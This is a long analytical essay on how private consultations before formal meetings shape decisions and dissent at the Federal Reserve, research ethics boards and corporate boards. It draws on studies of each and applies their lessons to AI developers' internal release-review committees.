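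The formulas in an earlier version, *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006), show how much a member's reputation can suffer when the public sees the committee disagree. Suppose the public thinks each of a committee's three members has a 50% chance of being competent. A competent member is always right, an incompetent one guesses, and no member knows which kind they are. If the public sees all three agree, it raises its estimate for each to 64%. If they split two to one, its estimate stays at 50% for the two in the majority and falls to 17% for the dissenter.

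Members who meet in private can hide a split by all defending the decision afterwards, and they may also be tempted to make a worse decision. Suppose that a rate change is justified only if all three members favour it. The public rates each member at 64% after a change, because it infers that they agreed, and at 46% after no change, because it suspects a split. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change the rate when only two of them favour it, which gives the public good reason to want to watch the meetings.

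Openness works if the public watches and the members have not talked beforehand. Each member does best by giving an honest opinion, since that is the opinion most likely to match the others'. Once all three have spoken, their reputations no longer depend on the decision, so they have no reason to distort it.

But all of them would do better still by meeting privately first. They could find out who disagreed, work out the best decision and then defend it together in public. The theory assumes that such a meeting has no downside for them, so they hold one, and the public again sees only agreement. Reviewers at an AI developer might do the same if they expected their minutes to reach a court or a regulator. The theory also assumes that members share everything they know in private, so it leaves out the finding that people examine evidence less well once they know which way their colleagues lean.

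### Governors and presidents before and after 1993

To test the theory, Swank and colleagues used a dataset in which the economist Ellen Meade had coded what members said and how they voted. They compared 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with 32 from 1994 to 1997, and left out 1993 because it is unclear when members realised that their words would become public. The figures below cover voting members only.

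| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes against the decision | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| by presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |
| Spoken disagreement with the chairman's proposal | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| by presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |

The contrast between governors and presidents is the best evidence that private talks made a difference. Both groups had the same chairman, faced the same national economy and knew the transcripts would be published, but only the governors joined the talks. A calmer economy or an equally shared fear of publicity should have quietened both groups about equally.

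Iaryczower and colleagues found the same contrast in a much longer record, from 1970 to 2008. They counted a member as disagreeing if the member's recommended rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. After 1993, the disagreement rate fell by about ten percentage points for the average governor and about four for the average president.

This evidence is still only suggestive, because the numbers in the table are small. If dissents had fallen by the same proportion in both groups, the governors would have cast two or fewer of the 13 later dissents by chance about 5% of the time. Even that figure is based on treating every vote as independent, although someone who dissents once is likely to dissent again.

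A bigger problem is that nobody has shown that the private talks began or became more frequent after 1993. Meyer joined the board in 1996, so he could not compare them with what came before. If Greenspan had been visiting governors all along, his visits cannot explain why the governors went quiet.

Governors may also have had more to fear from publication than presidents did, since Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more about reputation. If so, publishing the transcripts could have silenced governors more than presidents even if Greenspan had never spoken with them privately before meetings.

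Swank and colleagues also point out that 16 members spoke against the proposal and then voted for it in the later period, down from 27 in the earlier one. They take this as a sign that private talks had brought speech and votes into line. But spoken disagreement fell by about the same proportion, so members who spoke against the proposal were about as likely to then vote for it in the later period (59%) as in the earlier one (56%).

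### Fear of the record and better preparation

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, offer a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on private talks. Greenspan stated his proposal before asking for the others' views. A member who contradicted him on the record risked looking foolish when the transcript was released five years later, so fewer members did so. Their statistical model showed less spoken disagreement after 1993, even when they controlled for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

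Meade and Stasavage then looked at votes, which fear of the transcripts should not have affected because votes were public all along. They found that publication had indeed left votes unchanged. This seems to conflict with the fall from 35 votes against to 13. If other changes in those years account for the fall, there is much less left for private talks to explain. If they don't, fear of the transcripts can't be the cause, but private talks could be, since a chairman who knows the count in advance can amend his proposal or persuade a dissenter.

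Swank and colleagues doubt that the economy had become easier to manage. They count eight times in the later period when the committee departed from the course it had signalled at the previous meeting, compared with five in the earlier period. This is a rough measure of difficulty. Iaryczower and colleagues describe the Greenspan years as a whole as a time of steady growth and stable inflation, when members' recommendations were closer together.

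Members also had reasons to keep quiet long before the transcripts became public. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) studied earlier discussions and found that chairs could hold down dissent because dissenters lost influence over policy at later meetings.

Hansen and colleagues asked whether publication had also done some good. They compared newer members with experienced ones, expecting newcomers to react more strongly because they still have a reputation to make. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers began to use more figures and cover more topics. In the policy discussion that followed, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publication seems to have made them better prepared and more inclined to conform.

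To compare the two effects, the researchers measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over what Greenspan talked about, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But private talks could make this measure less reliable. If a new governor raised a subject with Greenspan on Monday and he discussed it at length on Tuesday, the transcripts would include Tuesday's discussion but not the conversation that prompted it.

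These explanations are compatible and probably all partly right. There is strong evidence that the formal meeting became more scripted and less argumentative after 1993. Meyer's account is good evidence that governors were having a livelier argument elsewhere a few years later. It is plausible that publication drove the argument out of the meeting, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Better decisions without better accountability

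Swank and Visser (2007) argue in *Is transparency to no avail?* that publishing the formal meeting can help even if members settle matters privately, because a private deal still has to hold in the public meeting. Suppose members have agreed to support a bad decision to look united. The member who cares least about reputation may be willing to dissent, but dissent makes everyone look worse, so it is worthwhile only if it changes the outcome.

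A single vote against a proposal rarely defeats it unless the rules require unanimity. Speaking out is more powerful because once the public knows that members disagree, the others have less to gain from pretending to agree, and enough of them may switch to defeat the proposal. The worse the private deal, the greater the temptation to break it, which limits how bad a deal members can make. The published version of *Is Transparency To No Avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2013) concludes that openness does not make members more accountable but might improve the decision.

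The drawback of private talks is that they have no voting rule, so the outcome may depend on who is most senior or persuasive. This makes it harder to predict than the outcome of a closed meeting with formal rules.

That argument assumes that every member joins the private talks, which was not true at the Fed. Swank and colleagues had earlier analysed a case in which two governors meet privately without the third member, a president. If two favourable opinions out of three are enough to justify a rate change, the president's opinion should decide when the governors disagree. But governors who want to hide their disagreement must agree on a position before they hear the president's opinion, and together they outvote the president. They will tend to choose no change, because that is the less harmful mistake, and the committee will miss some changes it should have made. A sponsor who consults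 only the nearby reviewers could likewise miss what the others know.

To test whether decisions improved, Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how often members would have recommended the right policy with and without publication. They found that publication helped in recessions and hurt in booms, with a gain overall. Members seem to have held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. The estimate's reliability depends on the model, which has to infer what the right policy was and doesn't include private talks.

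Central banks have since looked for a middle course. The Bank of England now publishes part of its transcripts. Ellen Meade recalled in an interview with Hays that in 2014 Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Fed in 2026, had advised the Bank to publish. In October 2026 Warsh announced that the Fed would hold some strategy meetings without a policy decision, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Those meetings might give presidents as well as governors a chance to argue before anyone has to vote.

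### The dissents of 2025 and 2026

The Fed has become more open since the 1990s. Ben Bernanke recalled in a speech he gave as chairman, published by the Cato Institute, that in 2002 the Fed began naming who voted which way in its post-meeting statements. This openness has not reliably produced a united front. Members cast 14 dissenting votes at five meetings in 2025 and 2026, one more than at all 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997.

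| Meeting | Governors against | Presidents against |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 1 | 2 |
| April 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| July 2026 | 0 | 3 |
| October 2026 | 1 | 1 |

The dissenters disagreed with each other. Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* recounts that in late 2025 Governor Stephen Miran wanted larger rate cuts while the dissenting presidents wanted none. The April 2026 meeting had four dissents, the most since October 1992, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). Miran again wanted a cut, while three presidents accepted the rate but objected to wording that hinted at future cuts.

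Warsh faced three dissenting votes at his second meeting as chairman, in July 2026. Kitco's *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026) notes that Paul Volcker had faced four at his second, more than a decade before the Fed agreed to publish transcripts. These votes show that publication does not have to suppress dissent. Hard economic times can divide a committee whether or not its transcripts will be published.

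Outsiders may also interpret disagreement differently now. The theory depends on them seeing a split as a sign of incompetence. But by November 2025 critics were accusing the committee of groupthink, and Christopher Waller, a governor, replied that different points of view were "the whole point in having a committee", as quoted in William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026*. When outsiders are suspicious of unanimity, dissenting can improve a member's reputation. Waller did worry about votes as close as seven to five, because one member changing sides could then reverse the policy.

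Presidents still dissent more often than governors. They hold five of the twelve votes but cast ten of the 14 dissents, and Miran alone cast three of the governors' four. KPMG's *Warsh's short-lived honeymoon* (2026) described governors as more cautious about dissenting publicly. It reported that by July some of them shared the three dissenting presidents' concern about inflation, though none voted with them. In October Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland bank, both dissented in favor of a rate rise. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a governor and a president had not dissented together since 1992. This must mean on the same side, since Miran and the presidents had dissented in opposite directions.

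The governors' caution fits the idea that they settle their differences privately, but it would look the same if they had more to lose by dissenting. Under the five-year rule, the transcripts of the 2025 meetings should start to appear around the end of 2030. They will show how freely members argued in the room, but not what the chairman told the governors beforehand.

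## Research ethics boards and advice given before the meeting

Scientists who want to run a study on people usually need prior approval from a research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US. Many boards talk to scientists before the meeting, much more openly than the Fed's chairman talked to his governors. The advice often comes from staff who don't vote, so a scientist can fix a weak proposal without learning how any member will vote. An AI developer could copy that arrangement, but it would first want to know whether the advice improves proposals and whether reviewers stay independent when scientists also talk to voting members.

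### From submission to decision

The investigator, who runs the study and acts as its sponsor, sends the board a protocol (a detailed research plan) and the consent form participants will sign. Staff check that the papers are complete. One or two members, known as primary reviewers, read the file closely and introduce the study at the meeting, where the full board discusses it and decides. The board then writes to the investigator to approve the study, refuse it or list the changes it requires.

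UK boards also question the researcher in person. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* describes a National Health Service board as having up to 18 volunteer members, two of whom read the application closely and lead the first discussion. The chair collects the questions, the researcher comes in to answer them, and the board then deliberates further and decides.

Investigators can also have informal conversations at almost every other stage:

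| Stage | What they discuss | Who speaks for the board | Do they usually vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Rules, past cases, drafts | Administrators or liaison staff | No |
| Staff check | Missing papers, unclear answers | Staff | No |
| Close reading | Doubts about the study itself | Primary reviewer or chair | Yes |
| After the letter | What the required changes mean | Staff, sometimes the chair | Staff no, chair yes |

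Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed US boards at work, recommends using most of these openings. She told Inside Higher Ed that researchers should talk to administrators before submitting, offer to speak with the primary reviewers and attend the meeting if they can. When she needed approval for her own research, administrators told her which concerns their board would and wouldn't have, based on studies it had seen before. That kind of advice passes the Californian test because it describes the board's past cases without revealing anyone's position on the present one, but a conversation with a primary reviewer could easily fail it.

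Boards differ in how much contact they allow between reviewers and researchers before a meeting. Some keep the primary reviewers anonymous, partly so that a junior scientist can criticise a senior colleague safely. By contrast, the director of one US board told an interviewer that he had removed 12 long-serving members, most of whom did not want to communicate with researchers before meetings. He wanted better relations with researchers and probably got them, but members chosen for their willingness to talk to researchers may also find it hard to refuse them.

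### What the advice changes

In 2007 a television report revealed that 716 Israeli soldiers had taken part in a trial of an anthrax vaccine, and several dozen of them later complained of side effects. The Israeli military rewrote its rules, and since 2008 every proposal has gone through a preparatory stage before the ethics board considers it. The board's secretary, medical specialists, research consultants, technical writers and lawyers help the investigator prepare it.

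Hassidim, Kayouf and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, followed the 377 proposals that entered this advisory stage between 2013 and 2015. About 90% of them changed as a result. The advisers excused 35 from full review, stopped 13 they considered beyond repair and sent 329 to the board. The board excused eight more, rejected 19 and approved 302, but it required further changes to 134 of those approved, or 44%. The paper also gives 47%, which fits if one adds the 19 rejections to the 134 and divides by all 329.

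The board evidently made its own judgments rather than simply deferring to its advisers. It approved 94% of the studies that reached it, which could reflect either careful preparation or lax reviewing, but its reasons for refusing the rest suggest that members reviewed studies carefully. It rejected four because the risk to soldiers outweighed the possible benefit, six because of weak data security, and one because soldiers on a training course might not have been able to give real consent.

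The advice itself looks less impressive. Of the 190 changes the board asked for, 40 only added a standard sentence to the consent form, such as a statement that refusing to take part would not affect the soldier's service. One might expect advisers who had worked on nearly every proposal to have caught those. Another 44 concerned scientific methods. Hassidim and colleagues give no revision rate for the years before 2008, so their figures can't show whether the board now has less to correct.

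Columbia University took a lighter approach and employed one person to advise anyone who asked. *A personalized Institutional Review Board Liaison Service* (Abedin, Teller and colleagues, 2020) reports 501 in-person consultations over 30 months. The liaison officer belonged to the boards' staff and attended their staff meetings, but a research institute whose mission is to speed up new treatments paid half of the salary. Of the 215 users who answered a survey, 85% found the service useful and none said otherwise, although the paper's summary reports this as 100% positive.

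The service's effect on the proposals is less clear. Abedin and colleagues took a random sample of 67 protocols whose teams had consulted the liaison officer and found that the boards had still sent back 25 of them. In eight cases, the reason was a topic the team had already discussed with the officer. Some of those teams had not followed the advice, and others had answered the board's reviewers unclearly. Half of the sample won approval within nine days of submission, but the study had no comparison group of protocols without help to show whether this was faster than usual.

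The ADAPTABLE trial shows how early contact can help with an unfamiliar proposal, which is closer to what AI reviewers face. It compared two common aspirin doses in 15,000 heart patients across many US hospitals. Patients consented online, often with no member of the study team present, which was new to many ethics boards. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* (Marquis-Gravel, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) reports that some hospitals' research teams arranged calls with board representatives before submitting. Those teams said the calls helped the board understand the new methods and helped the teams improve their documents.

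Boards also got changes that count as full repairs because they altered what would happen to participants. Some boards were uneasy about giving aspirin to people who weren't already taking it, so some hospitals admitted only current users and others added a warning about bleeding to the consent form. After boards objected that online consent would shut out people who don't use the internet, the trial's leaders added a second way to enrol.

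Even with the calls, the median wait for approval was 199 days, and individual hospitals waited from 31 to 474 days. Marquis-Gravel and colleagues report what the teams thought of the calls but do not compare waiting times at hospitals that made calls with those at hospitals that made none.

### What nobody counted

These programmes counted changes, days and satisfied users, but none measured harm to participants, which the boards exist to prevent. Research on ethics review in general has the same gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 198 papers on ethics review, of which 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants.

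Boards tend to publish the same kinds of information about themselves, such as review times. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) shows that full-board reviews in the third quarter of 2026 took a median of 22 days, 21 of them in the board's own office. These figures help scientists plan studies, but they don't measure whether the board missed something dangerous.

The number of changes a board requires is an unreliable measure because it depends on which board reads the proposal. When Stark gave 18 boards the same hypothetical proposal, their responses differed widely. If a board requires fewer changes after a researcher gets advice, the proposal may have improved, or the adviser may have known what that board likes to see. Meeting notes from HHS, the US health department, record a speaker's view that nobody yet knows how to judge whether boards are effective.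 Serious injuries in research are also rare enough that a single board could go years without learning much from them.

The case for early advice therefore rests on plausibility and on examples like the bleeding warning. It is a decent case, since removing a known fault improves a proposal, but none of this evidence shows that early advice makes people safer.

### Who speaks in the meeting

A private conversation with one member matters more if the other members haven't read the file, which is probably the case on many boards. Under Mid Michigan College's policy, the assigned reviewers lead the discussion, while the other members review only summary information and can ask for the full documents. This makes it easier for an investigator to start a persuasion cascade by winning over the assigned reviewers, who are the only members sure to have seen everything.

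Discussion follows a similar pattern at larger institutions. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied meetings at eight of the 25 US academic medical centres with the most federal health research funding. Primary reviewers and chairs contributed substantially to the discussion of each protocol, and the other members said little. The researchers concluded that smaller boards might do the job equally well. That follows if the quiet members add nothing, but a developer could instead try to get more of its reviewers to read the file.

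Silence is hard to interpret, though. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* warns that a few members often dominate because of their authority, expertise or personality, but it also notes that some proposals are straightforward. Counting who speaks doesn't show whose opinion prevailed, either. To measure how much primary reviewers determine the result, someone would have to ask every member for their view before and after the discussion.

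In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Charles Lidz says that committees need to assess all the criteria for approval, and suggests that the chair keep a checklist so that none goes undiscussed. He would let staff handle some criteria, such as the consent wording, if the board has a policy for this and the chair reviews their work. The staff who advised an investigator on the consent form might then also be the only people who checked it.

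The boards Stark observed almost always voted unanimously, and the most jarring dissent she saw was an abstention. In her account, members arrived with different views, argued, and mostly came to agree rather than hiding their disagreements. The result depended on whom the others accepted as the expert. If she is right, these boards were still debating in their meetings, whereas at the Fed the debate had moved out of the meeting.

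There are two reasons for caution. First, Stark studied boards that agreed to be recorded, after six others had refused. *Victims in Our Own Minds?* (Stark, 2007) describes the ones she studied in depth as among the better-functioning boards she had come across. Second, the official records would not settle the matter, because *Behind Closed Doors* (Stark, 2011) shows that they present the board as a single actor. An outsider reading them would have the same trouble as someone reading the invented company's minutes.

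### Trust in people the board knows

UK boards do little checking once a study is under way, so members have to decide whether they trust the researcher to follow the plan. In *Trust and regulatory organizations*, Hedgecoe describes how they decide, having sat in on 33 meetings of three boards in 2005 and 2006 and interviewed 31 of their members. He found that knowing the applicant made little difference when an application was straightforward but could decide the outcome when members had doubts. One member said they would never give "the benefit of the doubt to somebody I don't know" but might give it to somebody they knew.

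In one case, a researcher wanted to put complex organic molecules into healthy volunteers. A board that didn't know him had rejected the study on safety grounds. The board at his own hospital, which had seen an application from him every couple of meetings for years, approved it with one or two changes. Through this long contact, its members had learned of a large body of safety data that would not have fitted into any single application. But one member recalled sharing similar worries at first, until the board "just got 'worn down' by the sheer number of applications". Both accounts may be true, and the approval letter would look the same whether the board had been better informed or worn down.

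Another of the three boards distrusted one organisation so much that it required all of that organisation's future proposals to come back to it. As members got to know the research, they stopped repeating their questions and began to take things "a little bit more on trust". The organisation's applications became some of the least debated on the agenda, though members still doubted the scientific value of the work.

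In a third case, by contrast, members rejected a study even though they knew the applicant, a senior nurse, and trusted him to put the patient first. He wanted to test monitoring equipment on patients during heart attacks, and members worried that setting it up would interfere with resuscitation. They rejected the study because it would also run at hospitals where they knew nobody, and one member argued that a good design should remove the need to know the person involved. Stark heard the opposite argument on a US board, where a psychologist persuaded colleagues to stretch a recruitment rule, partly by arguing that the investigator was "very conscientious".

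UK members also use the face-to-face interview to judge character. They look for people who explain themselves clearly and respond well to criticism, because they expect such people to treat participants the same way. "If they didn't turn up we wouldn't know they're an idiot," one member told Hedgecoe. Another remembered two arrogant young researchers and thought the board might have approved their rather poor study if their manner hadn't counted against them.

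Some members were uneasy about judging a stranger's personality in five minutes, and Hedgecoe adds that a board may mistake nerves for evasiveness. Senior researchers are also better than beginners at negotiating with a board. Hedgecoe did not test whether the researchers whom boards trusted behaved better afterward, so the value of these impressions is unknown. He does point out that when a board trusts the wrong researcher, the participants are harmed and the board members usually face no consequences.

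Some boards come to see approval as the aim of review. *Ethical concerns in suicide research* reports that Australian boards more often met researchers individually about weak applications than invited them to address the full committee, and several interviewees said outright that the goal was to get applications approved. An adviser can reasonably have that goal, but it biases a member who votes on the application.

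### Answering questions in front of everyone

A board can get much of the benefit of early contact by having the investigator answer questions at the meeting. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health once found it unthinkable to judge a study without the investigator there. By the end of the 1960s the practice had faded, and, as Stark puts it, people had come to see investigators as "contaminants" of sound moral judgement. She thinks this was a mistake and says the two sides must talk before the board acts because talking is an efficient way to communicate.

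Two of the ethics boards at Johns Hopkins routinely invited investigators to their meetings, and two did not. Taylor, Currie and Kass (2008), in *A Study to Evaluate the Effect of Investigator Attendance on the Efficiency*, compared 50 protocols from each pair and found no significant difference in days to approval, letters exchanged or number of meetings. But after one board began inviting investigators, its average time to approval fell from 114 days to 70, and its average number of meetings fell from 2.4 to 1.7.

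Private contact may explain the conflict. Some chairs and primary reviewers contacted investigators before the meeting, and the files did not record it. Boards that never invited investigators may have been getting the same answers by telephone. Taylor and colleagues could not check this, so their study was inconclusive. They also sampled only approved protocols, so their figures cannot show whether attending improves an investigator's chances of approval.

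The Medical College of Wisconsin already had what it considered a robust pre-review when it began having the investigator and one colleague attend the meeting to answer members' questions on the spot. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* reports that turnaround fell to 20 days. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the drop is large, and it came on top of any time the pre-review had already saved.

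For independence, the main advantage of having investigators answer questions in the meeting is that every member hears the same answers. If an investigator explains a safety procedure to the primary reviewer by telephone, the other members hear it second-hand or not at all. Experiments on hidden profiles suggest that groups often fail to discuss facts known to only one member. Investigators who attend the meeting also have to leave at some point. On the UK boards Hedgecoe observed, members continued debating after the applicant had left, and visitors to US boards can't observe the formal vote.

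The drawback is that researchers can't fix a flaw before the meeting if it first comes up there. The ADAPTABLE trial's second enrolment route, for example, would have been hard to devise during the meeting.

### Early meetings on the record

The University of Wisconsin–Madison held conversations early and still let everyone know about them. Its institute for medical research has an outside committee that advises it once a year and approves nothing. *Optimizing external advisory committee meetings of Clinical and Translational Science Awards* (Casey, Burnside and Brasier, 2024) describes how the institute added three preliminary meetings in the months before the main one. Each was planned to last about four hours and included about three outside specialists and one or two committee members.

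Any employee could attend, and staff recorded everything except the advisers' private discussion. Staff then wrote a short summary, which the managers whose programmes were under discussion checked before the advisers made the final revisions and approved it. The managers added a note on how they planned to respond, and the full committee received all of this a week before it met.

The 18 people interviewed about the experiment liked it, though many had ties to the institute. They said the smaller meetings allowed more discussion and franker feedback. Those who had attended only the main meeting wanted more than a week with the summaries, and the organisers now plan to allow at least two weeks.

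A risk committee that votes would need to change the Wisconsin design by leaving the advisers' recommendations out of the summaries. It could still circulate the questions, the answers and any new test results. The Wisconsin summaries included the recommendations, so committee members learned what colleagues thought before they had discussed anything themselves. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments suggest that knowing colleagues' views would make members read the evidence less carefully.

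A harder problem is that interviewees thought contentious or confidential matters belonged in side conversations. If reviewers do this, they will again discuss the worrying topics off the record and leave the easy ones for the recorded meetings.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which covers AI research among other fields, does its early work in writing. Researchers who apply for certain grants describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A faculty panel replies, sometimes over several rounds, and the university holds back the money until the process is complete. This produces a record without anyone taking notes, though people may admit less in writing than in person. The same panel helps to improve a proposal and decides when it is good enough, so the contact is documented but the advisers are also the judges, whereas the Israeli design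 mostly separates the two roles.

### What an AI developer could borrow

Separating advisers from voters looks worth copying. A developer could employ people who know what the risk committee has asked for in the past to tell the release lead when test logs are missing or the safety case skips a required section. These advisers would not need a vote or any knowledge of how members were leaning. The Israeli figures suggest that a committee can still find fault with proposals that such advisers have already worked on.

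The arrangement would help with fewer problems at an AI developer, however. Ethics board staff can give good advice because they have seen hundreds of consent forms, and most new studies resemble old ones. A new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, so advisers would have fewer precedents to draw on. At the invented company, the security reviewer found the gap in the monitoring, and a general adviser might well have missed it. Developers will often have to choose between an adviser who doesn't vote and one who fully understands the problem.

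Ethics boards also decide far more cases than AI developers do. Columbia's seven boards take on about 2,200 new studies a year, so it makes sense for one or two members to read each file while the others rely on a summary. Most of those studies could harm only the people who enrol in them, whereas each release decision can affect millions of users who never signed a consent form. With so few decisions to make, a developer can have every reviewer read the evidence, and finding a fault in time matters more to it than saving weeks, as ethics boards try hard to do.

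Familiarity is probably a bigger danger inside a company than on an ethics board. UK boards have no formal ties to the institutions whose research they review, and they regularly see applicants they have never met. A developer's internal reviewers may have worked with the release lead for years, and they will see her again when the next model is ready. Because they know every sponsor, they could end up giving the benefit of the doubt in every unclear case. The heart-attack study suggests that, before voting, they could ask themselves whether the safeguards would still be good enough if people they had never met were running them.

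## Corporate boards and talks with directors before the meeting

Company directors also have to judge people they know well. A board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves budgets and other large decisions, and can dismiss the chief executive. Most directors work part-time and meet several times a year. Many count as independent, meaning roughly that they don't work for the company or do significant business with it. Some AI developers have given a committee of directors a role in overseeing safety, but ordinary boards are also a close comparison, because directors learn most of what they know from the person whose proposals they judge. The chief executive usually shapes the agenda, sends out the papers and decides which managers will speak.

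### What directors get to see

Few outsiders read a board's full minutes. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies that the state owned wholly or partly. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings and recorded what each person said. Directors spent more of their agenda hearing updates than making decisions, and management gave them more than one option for only about 1% of decisions.

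One of the companies had to replace a major strategic partner. The chief executive kept the board informed about the candidates, then chose one himself and announced his choice as an update. Two meetings later the directors approved the legal papers, the only decision they were asked to make on the matter.

Directors were partly responsible for this. Some asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions that would dramatically change the financial reports. The directors refused and told the quarrelling parties to agree first. They took a position only after the dispute had lasted for months.

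A chief executive can also stop sending the board bad news. At another of the companies, a young chief executive was good at launching projects but poor at daily operations. He regularly reported performance figures to the board, but stopped when they became bad enough. A release lead could similarly withhold a disappointing test result, and reviewers who had never seen that test before would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

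These chief executives had little formal power over their directors. They could not sit on the board, government ministers chose its members, and a director's reappointment did not depend on how the company performed. The sponsor could therefore do little to reward or penalize the directors, but they still depended on the sponsor for evidence.

### Calls, dinners and the inner board

In the week before a board meeting, a chief executive may call directors one at a time, brief the head of the audit committee about a problem in the accounts, and sit next to a likely doubter at dinner the night before. These conversations can include everything the release lead did in her week, from answering questions to counting votes.

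Directors lobby as well. For *The Contribution, Power and Influence of Part-time Board Members*, McNulty and Pettigrew (1996) interviewed 29 part-time chairs and outside directors of large UK companies. The chairs mostly relied on the authority of their position. The outside directors had less authority, so they persuaded colleagues, built coalitions and drew on relationships inside and outside the boardroom. They said they influenced many kinds of decision, not always in ways the executives wanted, and not only in a crisis. People probably overstate their influence in interviews, but the methods they described are believable. A director who wants to stop a proposal needs allies as much as the chief executive does, so a ban on canvassing would restrain a proposal's opponents as well as its supporters.

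Some of these talks take place before there is a proposal to vote on. McNulty and Pettigrew (1999), in *Strategists on the Board*, found that part-time directors could shape the ideas in a company's strategy and the process that produced them. Their influence depended partly on informal conversations between meetings. A director who questions a plan while managers are still forming it may change it more than a director who votes against the finished version.

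Some directors take part in talks outside meetings more than others. In case studies of four US companies, Stevenson and Radin (2015), in *The minds of the board of directors*, found an "inner board" of directors and chief executives who had ties outside meetings. These were the most influential members, and they thought alike about the company's problems. Stevenson and Radin conclude that strong ties led to shared views, though people who already agree may also seek each other out. Either way, five approvals are weaker evidence when three of the five people formed their opinion together. The other two heard only the formal discussion, like the Fed's reserve bank presidents, who missed the governors' private one.

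### How rarely boards vote no

The Israeli boards voted against management in 0.9% of their decisions and only partly sided with it in another 1.5%. Directors split their votes in 3.3% of decisions. These figures alone don't show whether the boards approved proposals without scrutiny or management prepared well, since a chief executive who expects a refusal can fix the proposal or drop it before the vote.

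Board votes can't show whether directors were satisfied. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that each thought the chief executive's proposed budget needed substantial cuts. One demanded a new budget with large cuts, some of which the directors specified. At the other company, the chief executive said he regarded the directors' intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his budget unchanged. The second board's vote was recorded in the data as agreement with management, although its directors had also wanted substantial cuts.

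Boards were more active than their votes suggest. They asked for more information on 8% of the items they discussed and took the initiative on 8.1%, though sometimes only to change a few details of a lease. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal. Likewise, an AI developer checking whether its reviewers were doing their job would learn more from the questions they asked and the changes they obtained than from how often they refused approval.

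Boards rejected, at least in part, 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits but only 1% of those on business matters. Directors may find it easier to judge a bonus for themselves than a business plan that only management fully understands. If that is the reason, a proposal to release a new AI model is more like the business plan than the bonus.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that minutes leave out conversations held elsewhere, but they believe most of a board's work happens in its meetings. Their own material gives some reason to doubt this. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so, and at least two of the departures looked voluntary but were not. One was that of the young chief executive who had stopped reporting his figures. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person,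 and some of them told him so several times. He found a good job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Someone who only counted votes would have missed this decision, which was probably the board's most important of the year. The researchers based their account of these departures on short interviews with directors.

### Chinese directors who must publish their dissents

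Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose promptly how their independent directors vote, including who dissents, on what and why. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which directors dissented.

The 859 proposals were a tiny share of those that boards considered. In a 2004 survey of 204 companies that Jiang and colleagues cite, the average board met 7.4 times a year and reviewed 3.6 proposals at each meeting, or about 27 a year. At that pace, a thousand companies would have reviewed about 240,000 proposals in nine years, and 859 is less than 0.4% of that. China had 2,494 listed companies by 2012, so the true share was probably lower.

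Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal to find out who dissents. Comparing directors across companies could mislead, because good companies may attract both careful directors and sound proposals, which would make it look as if careful directors rarely object. Within the same board, younger directors and those with a stronger public reputation to protect dissented more often. Directors in their second three-year term, the last that the rules allow, dissented more than colleagues in their first, who could still hope for reappointment.

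*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, the published version of a study by Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna, also found that directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who appointed them had left the board, or during the 60 days before a chair's departure. Some may have had doubts for years and waited until it was safe to voice them. A departing chair may also bring worse proposals, but that wouldn't explain why second-term directors objected to proposals that their first-term colleagues accepted.

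Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, but people outside the boardroom reacted to it. In the week when a dissent became public, press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its usual level and its shares fell by an average of 2.6%. Banks lent less to these companies, and regulators took more enforcement action against them. So a recorded dissent can be useful even if the dissenter loses the vote, as long as somebody with the power to act reads it.

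Dissent had mixed results for the directors themselves. Jiang and colleagues list a lower chance of reappointment among the costs, and some directors lost their seats before their terms ended. But dissenters later gained more seats at other companies than colleagues who stayed quiet on the same board, and regulators were less likely to punish them for the company's wrongdoing. Khanna and Ma (2013), in a summary of their research, suggested that the job market might also punish directors who openly challenge management. The comparison within boards is the stronger evidence, but a director deciding how to vote could reasonably worry about losing the seat or being punished by the job market.

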